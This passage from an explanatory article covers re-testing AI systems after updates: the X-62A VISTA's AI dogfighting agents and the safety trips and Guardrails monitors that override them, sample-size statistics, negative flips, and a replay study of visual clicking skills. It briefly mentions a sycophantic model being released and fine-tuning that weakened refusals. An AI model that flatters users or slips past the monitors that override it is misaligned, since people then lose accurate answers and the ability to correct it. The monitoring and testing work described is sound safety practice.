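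A basic re-test would take little work compared with the harm it could catch. A team could ask the eight standard questions in their usual form and again in the style of the fine-tuning data, collecting 100 answers to each version from both the old and the new model. Another model could probably grade the resulting 3,200 short answers within hours. The team would still need to read some of them, because the two grading models that Schreiber and Goldstein compared agreed only moderately. It should also repeat the refusal test, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged refusals.

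## New flight software between sorties of the X-62A test jet

Engineers can first test retrained flight software in a simulator, but no simulator matches the aircraft exactly, so at some point the new version has to fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, did this repeatedly on a single modified F-16 fighter jet, the X-62A VISTA. They could do so because a separate, much older safety system took control from the new software whenever the jet came close to a limit.

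DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019. It develops agents, which are programs that read the state of the aircraft and send it flying commands. In August 2020 the best of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft next, but according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the X-62A let it skip that phase and save a year or more.

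The two-seat X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, such as a business jet or a drone. An agent sends its commands to a simulated aircraft, and the real jet reproduces that aircraft's motion. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), the team uses a simulated F-16 even to evaluate an F-16, because real ones differ slightly from each other. An agent trained on a similar model should meet fewer surprises in the air.

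### How quickly the software changed

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official Air Force account. *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) repeats both figures from a Defense Department update and gives the dates of the flights. *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (The War Zone) adds that the flights took place in three test windows and that the agents were reprogrammed almost daily.

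That makes about 4,800 changed lines per flight, but the number is a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining a neural network can alter every weight without changing any code. Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that coordinated the changes, also lists changes well beyond the agents, including to control laws, network constraints, test points and other software on board.

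The shortest published interval between flights is just under two hours, on 9 December 2022, when the jet flew with one AI system and then took off again with another. The second system came from a different programme, run by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so the interval shows how fast a crew can load an existing agent but not how fast a team can retrain one. For changed agents, AFRL reports only that its team can update an agent from flight data and fly it again "within hours".

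Those hours also leave out a lot of earlier work. Training for ACE could take years, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the quick changes corrected agents that could already fly. The team also took longer when more was at stake. It had been preparing and running tests since April when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet on 2 May 2024.

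### The route of an updated agent

Retraining starts in simulation, where an agent learns by reinforcement learning in fights against simulated opponents. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes in *Autonomy for the World* millions of simulated dogfights a day, in a league where the best agents meet increasingly capable opponents.

In the automated checks that came next, Shield AI expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and to lose its own aircraft in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. It also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls and how accurately it aimed the gun. Johns Hopkins APL built the training rules and safety protocols into its software and looked for problems with them before each flight.

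A new version can meet a pass mark of this kind and still lose fights that the old version won, which are called negative flips. Shield AI doesn't say whether its engineers compared versions fight by fight.

Engineers then test the agent on the real flight computer, a step called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The computer receives simulated sensor readings, runs the agent, and sends the resulting commands to a simulated aircraft. This can expose faults that don't appear on an office computer, like the one behind Tesla's false braking in 2021. The step is unusually quick with the X-62A because the parked jet serves as its own ground simulator. Engineers can change the software on the aircraft, test it there, and fly with the same computer.

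Shield AI's engineers also met the test pilots after each flight to discuss whether the agent had made sensible decisions and whether a pilot could have anticipated them. On early flights, the pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into training. The agent's approaches were more precise and safer on later flights. Neither Shield AI nor Johns Hopkins APL says who signs off on a changed agent or how long the review takes.

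In flight, a human pilot first brings the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in the front seat then loads an agent from a tablet and presses a button to give it control. An instructor pilot with special training sits in the back seat and can switch everything off at any moment, which returns the jet to its ordinary F-16 controls. Only three people had this training in late 2022.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results, which the earlier steps had missed. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes. The safety pilots never had to use their switch in these dogfights.

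### The safety trips

A run-time monitor is a simpler system that watches a model in use and overrides it when a set limit is about to be crossed. On the X-62A, a set of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s does this. They monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

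The Air Force replaced much of the jet's computing in 2022 but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this was "hugely important" because the school was handing the aircraft to completely unproven robots. The school still rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

The monitor has to handle each kind of limit differently. For load, the force that presses the crew into their seats in a hard turn, it can block any command above the maximum. For speed, it has to lower the nose or add thrust before the wings lose lift. Lowering the nose loses height, so a speed recovery close to the ground can break the altitude limit. Separation is harder because the monitor controls only one of the two aircraft. Kohler reports that the dogfighting jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was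 their closing speed, and they had been heading straight at each other, they would have met in just over a second. The monitor therefore has to predict where both jets will be, because it would be too late to act once they were too close.

### Working out when to take over

Gray also said that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first, and then slowly improve. An altitude floor shows why. Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet, the minimum Shield AI gives for its flight tests. The jet loses height during the delay before the recovery begins, and then loses more while it pulls out of the dive. If it descends at *v* feet per second, the delay lasts *t* seconds, and the pull-up slows the descent by *a* feet per second every second, then

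takeover height = floor + *v* · *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

If the jet is descending at 300 feet per second and pulls up after a one-second delay with a net acceleration of twice gravity (about 64 feet per second squared), it loses 300 feet during the delay and about 700 during the recovery. To keep the jet above 10,000 feet, the monitor must therefore take over no lower than 11,000 feet.

| Descent rate | Delay | Height lost in delay | Height lost in recovery | Takeover height |
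|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ft/s | 1 s | 300 ft | 700 ft | 11,000 ft |
| 300 ft/s | 3 s | 900 ft | 700 ft | 11,600 ft |
| 600 ft/s | 1 s | 600 ft | 2,800 ft | 13,400 ft |
| 600 ft/s | 3 s | 1,800 ft | 2,800 ft | 14,600 ft |

Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height lost in the recovery, so a fixed trigger height would be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow ones. The three-second rows represent a person who has to notice a warning and grasp the stick. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes using simulated flights to calibrate such warnings, and likewise argues that an alert is useful only if the pilot still has time to abort the manoeuvre.

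The table assumes that the descent rate stays constant during the delay, but the agent may still be steepening the dive. If it adds 32 feet per second to the descent rate during the one-second delay, a jet that started its recovery sequence at 11,000 feet would bottom out about 170 feet below the floor. A careful designer therefore assumes the worst command the agent could send while it still has control, and adds a margin for errors in the altitude reading.

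Under that assumption, the takeover height in the formula depends on the aircraft, the delay and the pull-up, not on the agent's weights, so it stays the same even if engineers retrain the agent overnight. The evidence for the boundary therefore carries over from one version to the next, although little of the evidence about the agent does.

### A monitor that shares the controls

The X-62A's trips switch the experimental software off completely, which interrupts the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor that they flew on the same jet in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It finds the smallest margin *h* that the manoeuvre would leave to any limit, and mixes the commands accordingly:

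command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the monitor intervenes. With a made-up β of 0.01 per foot, the backup has under 1% of the control when the margin is 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

A human pilot flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. The researchers set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a boundary on the map. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and did not cross the boundary, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it.

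The load exceeded its limit several times, by fractions of a g. The guardrails had capped the command correctly, but the jet overshot because its real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the software's simple model. The researchers could add a margin or use a better model. More importantly, the overshoot shows that their mathematical guarantee applies to the modelled aircraft, and holds for the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

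A hostile human pilot is a demanding test but cannot fully replace a learned agent. An agent might reverse its commands many times a second, which no pilot can do. Even with a human pilot, Guardrails let the jet bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related monitor with a neural network on a course towards another aircraft, but only in simulation.

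### What the monitor leaves untested

The aircraft also lost speed rapidly on some of the Guardrails flights. The software had no rule about this, and its model of the aircraft left out changes in airspeed. The researchers now suggest limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. They proposed these limits only after the hazard appeared in flight, much as OpenAI added sycophancy tests only after releasing a sycophantic model.

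A monitor also depends on conditions that people have to maintain. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural-network wingman, assumes two aircraft in formation, flight paths planned in advance and no enemy. A minimum altitude keeps the aircraft clear of terrain. These assumptions are reasonable on a test range, but most would fail in a war. The backup manoeuvre has the same weakness, because a level turn away from a boundary is safe over the Mojave Desert but could get the aircraft shot down in front of an enemy fighter.

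The boundary needs its own regression tests whenever it or the aircraft changes. A heavy new pod under the jet, for example, could lengthen the pull-up, making the takeover height wrong even though nobody had edited the monitor. After the 2022 upgrade, the Air Force spent part of the autumn flying the X-62A without any AI to check that the ordinary F-16 controls still worked alongside the new computers.

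Even a perfect monitor doesn't measure how well the agent fights, since an agent that flew in gentle circles would never trip a limit. When the Defense Department announced the dogfights, it did not tell DefenseScoop which side had won, though Kendall had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". That structure matters a great deal, because an agent may have learned to win only against the opponents and from the starting positions it trained on.

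A monitor of this kind also cannot establish that the agent makes the right choices. The ACE team trained and tested its agents on combat training rules, such as keeping a clear line of fire, and one of the programme's members reported no violations. Software can check a line of fire if it knows where every friendly aircraft is, but it has no direct measurement, as it does for altitude, of whether the aircraft ahead is a legitimate target.

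These gaps are tolerable in a test programme. The flights were meant to show how well the agents fought, and the trips made it safe to test that in the air. But the trips don't justify sending a retrained agent into combat after a few hours, because only the evidence about the boundary carries over to the new version. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. It would at least be useful to compare how often the monitor had to step in for each version. If a new agent causes six trips in ten flights and the old one caused only one, something has probably got worse, even though every flight ended safely.

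### Flights in 2025 and 2026

The X-62A's next users applied the method to harder tasks. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students helped develop an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the company trained the agent on billions of simulated missions within hours, tested updates just as quickly and sent them to the jet in the field. The students flew more than 100 test points. They also gave feedback on software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, which could show a team when simulated re-tests no longer reliably predict behaviour in flight. The figures come from Lockheed's press release, which leaves it unclear whether the agent went through one round of flying and retraining or many.

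The X-62A had long received its opponents' positions from a computer or a cooperating jet. In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, an agent used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, added an outside company's agent and tested stricter safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. The Air Force Test Center says that engineers completed the ground testing within three months, which is fast for a military aircraft but far slower than re-testing within hours. A team can swap an agent between flights when the rest of the system stays the same, but new sensors and safety rules change conditions that engineers assumed in earlier tests.

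The Air Force is also moving the method to more ordinary jets. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 from VENOM, a programme that fits standard F-16s with an autonomy kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents flying together. The agents will then have to keep a safe distance from each other as well as from human pilots, and retraining one agent could change how the others behave.

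### Flying without a safety pilot

All these jets carry a pilot, but the drones the Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters will not. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a flight of an uncrewed jet that relied on several layers of safety protection. The agents had first gone through millions of simulation hours, flights on the X-62A, and hardware-in-the-loop and ground tests for the XQ-58A.

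On an aircraft without a pilot, nobody on board can take control after a safety trip. The automatic system must therefore steady the aircraft and then either fly it home and land it or bring it down where it will hurt no one, and engineers have to test all of these functions too. An operator on the ground can help, but the radio link adds to the delay, and an enemy may jam it completely. In a descent of 600 feet per second, two extra seconds mean the takeover must start 1,200 feet higher.

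A drone puts fewer people at risk, so a commander can accept losing one in a test over empty desert. The pilot's ability to notice a hazard that nobody has written down is harder to replace. The monitor is better at preventing a collision one second away, because a person reacts too slowly, but it was pilots who realised that Shield AI's agent was closing in too fast.

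## An experiment in cheap re-testing after a model change

The safety trips on the X-62A let engineers fly a new agent before they knew how well it would behave. Most AI systems have no such backup, so a team that has just changed a model must judge the new version from the tests it can run in the time available. The team needs to know how much it can learn from a given number of tests, and whether results from the old version can replace some of the new tests.

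### How many tests a failure rate needs

If a new version's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is less than 5% for any *p* above about 3/*n*, so if no test fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which doctors use for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

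By this rule, 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the system fails at most 1% of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of 0.1%. The exact numbers are 299 and 2,995, according to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding when an AI system may stay in use. A claim of 10% needs only 29 tests.

The team needs more tests if any fail. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 473 tests with one failure and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the required number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and suggests adding tests in stages, only while the early results leave a pass achievable.

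Requiring zero failures also rejects some good models. A version that fails one time in 1,000, a tenth of what a 1% limit allows, will still fail at least once in 300 tests about 26% of the time. If the team then repeats the test until it sees no failures, worse versions will pass as well.

All these numbers assume that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions the system will meet. Tests are not independent if they use 300 sonar images of the same seabed from one mission, or 300 rewordings of one question. If the images come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry about as much information as 55 independent images, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes how to correct for such groups of related questions.

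Published zeros often lack this information. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report them. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each, so neither count can be used directly as *n*. When a developer reports 0% without any count, the figure may have been rounded, so there may still have been failures.

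For very rare failures, no practical number of ordinary tests is enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed test budget there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative. A service that answers a million requests a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

### Running both versions on the same cases

A team that already has a working model may need to know only whether the new version is better or worse. Running both versions on the same cases answers this with fewer tests, because a case that is hard for both affects both scores equally.

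In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the new version corrected 70 of the old one's mistakes and made 50 negative flips, meaning errors on images the old version had classified correctly. With *b* corrections and *c* negative flips in *n* cases, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is approximately

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives a gain of 2.0 ± 2.1 percentage points, or about −0.1 to 4.1. The new version is probably better, but the data are just compatible with no improvement. If the flips kept occurring at the same rates, the lower end would reach zero with about 1,150 images. The team would need about 2,350 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

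The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the two versions differ. If the new version had corrected 30 mistakes and made 10 new ones, the gain would still be two points, but the interval would run from 0.8 to 3.2. An update that changes few answers is therefore easier to judge than one that changes many, even when both raise accuracy by the same amount.

The negative flip rate is much less uncertain than the average. The 50 negative flips put the true rate between roughly 4% and 6.5%, so the team can be confident that the update broke something even before it can tell whether the update helped on average.

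Comparing versions also saves labelling. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people need to label only the cases where the two versions disagree. If both call an object a rock, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. For versions that disagree on at most 10% of cases, Renggli and colleagues calculated that 2,188 labels are enough to measure the change to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. Labelling those cases would take about three hours at five seconds each.

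Some updates can be re-tested without labels. If the old and new versions disagree on only 0.3% of a set of cases, accuracy on that set cannot have fallen by more than 0.3 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a test on this fact. In its experiments, 98% of harmless updates, such as routine retraining and compression for small hardware, passed without any labels.

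The shortcut has two weaknesses. It shows which version is better but not whether either is good enough. If an enemy introduces a new type of mine, both versions may give the same wrong answer, "rock". The shortcut also works better for short answers such as "mine" or "rock" than for paragraphs, because two differently worded paragraphs may mean the same thing.

Teams can also save time by stopping early. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) selects the examples most useful for telling two language models apart, and uses a test that allows the team to check the result as it goes. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because a team that recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first good result will approve bad updates more than 5% of the time.

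### Showing the new model what the old one saw

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tried to reduce testing in another way, by reusing records from the old model. They studied models that operate desktop software by processing a screenshot and clicking. These models often miss small buttons, so developers write short programs, called visual skills, that make the model examine the screen more closely before it clicks. One skill prompts the model for the button's rough location, enlarges that area and then prompts it for the click. Another divides the screen into quarters, has the model choose one, and repeats this up to three times.

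A skill that helps one model may hinder another. A model that can find a button without the skill may miss it when the skill enlarges the wrong area. After changing models, the team must decide whether to keep each stored skill or suspend it and let the model click directly.

The researchers studied two changes between Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. They tested four skills of their own and a simplified version of a published one. The tasks came from the benchmarks ScreenSpot-Pro, which mostly uses professional applications on large screens, and UI-Vision, which uses open-source applications. A click counted as correct if it landed inside the target.

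The thorough way to re-test a skill is to run it in full on the new model, which takes two to four requests per task. Zhang and colleagues compared this with replay, which takes one request. In replay, the new model receives the enlarged views that the old model chose, saved from the earlier evaluation, and only has to click.

Replay has the same weakness here as with recorded drives. If the old model enlarged the wrong corner of the screen, the new model cannot enlarge a different one. The researchers also ran the full skill on some of the tasks to measure how far off replay was.

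### The estimate, term by term

For each skill, the researchers estimated how much it adds to the new model's accuracy:

estimated gain = *R* + Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) · *C*ₕ − *D*

*D* is the new model's accuracy when it clicks directly, without the skill. *R* is its accuracy in replay, with the old model's views. The middle term is the correction. To compute it, the team sorts the *N* tasks into groups, with *N*ₕ tasks in group *h*, then picks a few tasks at random from each group and runs the skill afresh on them. *C*ₕ is the average amount by which these fresh runs beat replay on the same tasks. The sum weights each group by its share of all tasks.

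Suppose there are 100 tasks. The new model gets 60 right by clicking directly and 66 right in replay, so the estimated gain from replay alone is 6 points. On 80 of the tasks, the replayed click lands close to the model's direct click, and on the other 20 it lands somewhere else. The team runs the skill afresh on ten tasks from each group. In the first group, the fresh runs do as well as replay. In the second group, they get two more of the ten tasks right than replay does, a difference of 20 points. The correction is 80% × 0 + 20% × 20 = 4 points, and the estimated gain is 66 + 4 − 60 = 10 points.

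If each fresh run takes three requests, this costs 260 requests, against 400 for direct clicks and full runs on all 100 tasks.

The example also shows that a single run can change the correction a lot. If just one of the ten fresh runs in the large group had succeeded where replay failed, the correction would have grown by 8 points (80% × 1/10), and the estimated gain would have been 18 points. Fresh runs remove a systematic error from the estimate but add a random one, so they improve the estimate only if the systematic error is larger.

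Zhang and colleagues sorted tasks into four groups, one of which held the unreadable answers. They sorted the rest by whether the replayed click agreed with the direct click and whether it had moved far from the old model's click. This sorting doesn't require knowing the right answers. They assigned more fresh runs to groups that were large or in which earlier tests had shown bigger differences between replay and the full skill.

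### Prediction-powered inference

The correction belongs to a family of methods known as prediction-powered inference, which combine many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form. To estimate an average, the team takes

λ · (average prediction on the unmeasured cases) + average of (measurement − λ · prediction) on the measured cases

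The first part uses the predictions, and the second part corrects for their error. If the measured cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. With λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of the team's measurements. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as that average.

The method saves more fresh runs when replay predicts their results more closely. Suppose a skill is right on 70% of tasks, and replay gives a different result from a fresh run on 10% of tasks. The variance of the fresh results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the variance of the differences is at most 0.10. With the same number of fresh runs, the corrected estimate of the skill's accuracy has about half the variance, so the team could get the same precision from about half as many runs. If replay gave a different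 result on 30% of tasks, the corrected estimate could be less precise than an estimate from the fresh runs alone, unless the team reduced λ.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores without replay, using the few scores already measured and older models' results. For eight models released in early 2025, the typical error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. These predictions are accurate enough to help a team choose which benchmarks to run. Using them in place of the benchmarks would be risky, because a regression is a departure from the usual pattern, which such predictions are likely to miss.

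### What the skills gained and what replay missed

Zhang and colleagues made every decision using one set of applications, then scored those decisions on a second set they had not touched before. The gains below are from the second set.

| Benchmark | New model | Accuracy when clicking directly | Gain from the five skills, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Sonnet 5.5 | 74.0% | 10.4 to 17.7 |
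| ScreenSpot-Pro | Opus 5.5 | 76.0% | 12.5 to 16.7 |
| UI-Vision | Sonnet 5.5 | 83.3% | −10.4 to −5.6 |
| UI-Vision | Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | −6.2 to 0.0 |

Every skill helped on ScreenSpot-Pro, and none helped on UI-Vision. Screen size may explain part of this difference. The researchers shrank every screenshot to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, which left a typical ScreenSpot-Pro target 8 pixels across and a UI-Vision target 16, and enlarging the picture helps more when the target is smaller. The kind of application mattered more than the choice of model, so a team that re-tested its skills on the wrong applications would have made the wrong decision no matter how many tests it ran.

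Replay was accurate for most tasks. On 71 to 89% of them, the replayed click agreed with the new model's direct click and was close to the old model's. On these tasks, fresh runs and replay differed by less than two points when averaged over the skills, though the difference for single skills ranged from −5.7 to 8.1 points. The results are close partly because these are mostly easy tasks that the model gets right either way.

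The errors came mainly from the 4 to 18% of tasks in which none of the old model's enlarged views contained the target. Replay got at most 9% of these tasks right, while the new model got 21 to 45% right when it chose its own views.

### Why the correction did not pay

The researchers then compared methods for deciding which skills to keep. They scored each method by a model's average accuracy across their own four skills when the model used the kept skills and clicked directly instead of using the suspended ones. The last column gives the approximate number of requests per skill on UI-Vision.

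| How the team decides | UI-Vision, Haiku to Sonnet | UI-Vision, Sonnet to Opus | ScreenSpot-Pro, Haiku to Sonnet | ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet to Opus | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old decisions | 83.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 0 |
| Replay alone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 190 |
| Fresh runs on a quarter of tasks | 79.7% | 82.1% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 160 |
| Replay corrected by the same number of fresh runs | 80.4% | 82.9% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 260 |
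| Full runs on all tasks | 79.3% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 350 |
| Best possible decisions | 83.3% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 90.6% | |

Corrected replay never beat replay alone, though it cost a third more. It scored 0.2 to 3.0 points lower, but all the intervals for this difference included zero once the researchers allowed for having tested only a few applications. The result therefore doesn't show that correction makes decisions worse. At equal cost, corrected replay also did no better overall than spending the whole budget on fresh runs.

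Testing every task did worse than testing nothing when Sonnet replaced Haiku on UI-Vision. On the 96 test tasks, one skill raised accuracy by one point, which is a single task, and another left it unchanged. The team kept both because the rule was to keep any skill that did not lower accuracy. On the new applications, the two skills lowered accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 points.

This could happen because the interval for paired comparisons is wide. If a skill changes the outcome on 15% of 96 tasks, the 95% interval extends almost 8 points in either direction, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. A stricter rule would have helped in this case, but the researchers found that requiring a minimum gain raised scores on UI-Vision by up to 4.0 points and lowered them on ScreenSpot-Pro by up to 3.2.

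### No skill's value was reversed

Keeping the old decisions required no new tests and was the best possible choice in three of the four cases. This does not show that re-testing is unnecessary, because the experiment had no clear reversals to detect. Zhang and colleagues looked for skills that clearly helped one model and clearly hurt its successor, or the reverse, and found none. Skills did become more or less useful, by up to 6.9 points on the final applications.

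A re-test is valuable when the right decision has changed and the team would not otherwise notice. If the right decision is the same, measuring again can only confirm it or, through bad luck, overturn it. The experiment therefore measured each method's cost and random error, but not its ability to catch a harmful change. Replay's good result in the fourth case was also partly luck, because replay usually underestimated the skills and most of the skills in that case happened to be harmful.

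Zhang and colleagues therefore do not recommend replay as a general rule. They tested only changes to larger models from one company, and a move to a smaller model could make replay too optimistic, because the stored views would come from a model that was better at choosing them. They also hit a usage limit partway through, so they cut the number of tasks and reduced the number of their own skills from eight to four. A more informative experiment would include changes known to reverse a skill's value, if necessary by deliberately spoiling some skills for the new model, and count how many of these reversals each method catches.

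Replay works better when engineers can limit it to the part of a system that did not change. *Chronicle* (2026) records everything an AI agent does during a failure, such as issuing a wrong refund. To test a repair, it runs the new code only at chosen points and supplies every other response from the record. In six recorded failures, these tests flagged every version without the repair and passed the repaired ones. The recording stays valid unless the new code makes a request that the old code never made. Chronicle partly checks for this by counting calls.

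### Choosing tests by what changed and what is at stake

After a model changes, a team with a fixed budget has to decide which earlier results still hold. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the team needs to re-examine only the evidence whose conditions the update changed. The task definition and scoring rules may still apply, but claims about the model's answers need new tests. How much to re-test should depend on the stakes, how much the team knows about the change, and how broad a claim it wants to make.

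Srivastava turns this idea into a procedure. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its instructions or a safety control, and how critical each one is. Reassessment follows a change to any of these components, an incident, signs of drift, an expansion of what the system may do, or the evidence's expiry date. The default response depends on the size of the change and which component changed.

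| The evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person reviews it | Repeat the test | Evidence no longer counts |
| Moderately | No action | A person reviews it | Repeat the test |
| Slightly | No action | No action | A person reviews it |

On the X-62A, for example, the evidence for the takeover height remains valid after retraining the agent, but not after adding a heavy pod under the jet.

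The weak point is that someone has to write the dependency lists correctly. In Srivastava's made-up example, an agent issues refunds and a separate server blocks any refund over a limit. Testers force 60 excessive refunds through to the server, and it blocks them all. A major change to the model cancels this evidence, although the test was of the server and not the model, so testers have to repeat it unnecessarily. The opposite mistake, leaving out a real dependency, would let a fault go undetected, as when Tesla's driving software turned out to depend on a chip waking up properly. Srivastava's rule for evidence with no list is to repeat the test after any change larger than a patch.

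The size of a change is just as hard to judge. Even a new random starting point, which most engineers would call a patch, can cause many negative flips. It would be safer to treat any retraining as a major change until a count of disagreements shows otherwise. The framework has no rule for the combined effect of many patches. Srivastava states that nobody has tested whether any part of the framework improves decisions.

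Changes outside the model need tests too. *RAGFlip* (2026) warns that upgrading the search component that finds documents for a question-answering system can cause negative flips. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code for databases and logins stayed stable while tasks with strict output formats often broke. One model wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A database function also passed every test one day and failed one the next, with no announced change of model. That may have been chance or an unannounced change by the supplier. A team that re-tests only when the version number changes would miss an unannounced change.

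*CASPER* (2026) tries to automate the choice of tests. It groups the tests for a language-model system by similar behaviour, then uses logs of the system's actions to rank the groups by how likely a change is to have affected them. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which tests to run first, but a poor reason to skip the rest, because Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts negative flips across tasks and updates.

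The severity of a failure should affect how many tests it gets as much as its likelihood does. Suppose a team can run 3,000 tests for ten kinds of failure. If it divides them equally, each kind gets 300 tests, and finding no failures would limit the rate of each to 1%. If one kind could kill someone and the others are a nuisance, the team could instead run 2,100 tests for the dangerous kind and 100 for each of the others. Finding no failures would then limit the rate of the dangerous kind to about 0.14% and each of the others to 3%.

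*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of high-value test cases, drawn from the system's main uses and past failures, after every change of model, instructions or documents. This is a good way to catch known faults quickly, but the rule of three doesn't apply because the cases are not a random sample of use. If the system passes tests for 300 past failures, those faults have not returned, but it could still fail more than 1% of the time in use.

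### How a test set wears out

A held-out test set also becomes less reliable with use, even if no developer sees the cases in it. Suppose engineers train 20 new versions that are all exactly as good as the old one, and compare each with it on the same 1,000 images. If each version differs from the old one on about 120 images, its measured gain will vary by about 1.1 points by chance. The highest-scoring of the 20 will appear about two points better than the old version. An engineer who sees only that version's score may mistake this gain for a real improvement.

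The problem grows when engineers use each result to design the next version, because they adapt the model to the quirks of one test set. Renggli and colleagues addressed this with ease.ml/ci, a system that brought continuous integration to machine learning. In ordinary software development, continuous integration means that every code change is tested automatically and the developer learns whether it passed. With ease.ml/ci, a team could require, for instance, that a new version of a model be at least two points more accurate than the old one, or that it change no more than 10% of the answers.

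They used a standard formula to calculate how many labelled cases a team needs to measure a model's accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability.

| Use of the test set | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One version | 46,000 |
| 32 versions, developers learn no results | 63,000 |
| 32 versions, developers learn after each whether it passed | 157,000 |

The last number is so high because the developers learn whether each model passed or failed. After 32 rounds there are 2³², or about 4 billion, possible sequences of results, and each could lead the developers to a different model. The test set must be large enough to give the right answer for all of them. When a set has served its planned number of tests, ease.ml/ci alerts the developers that they need a new one, and they may then have the old set for their own use.

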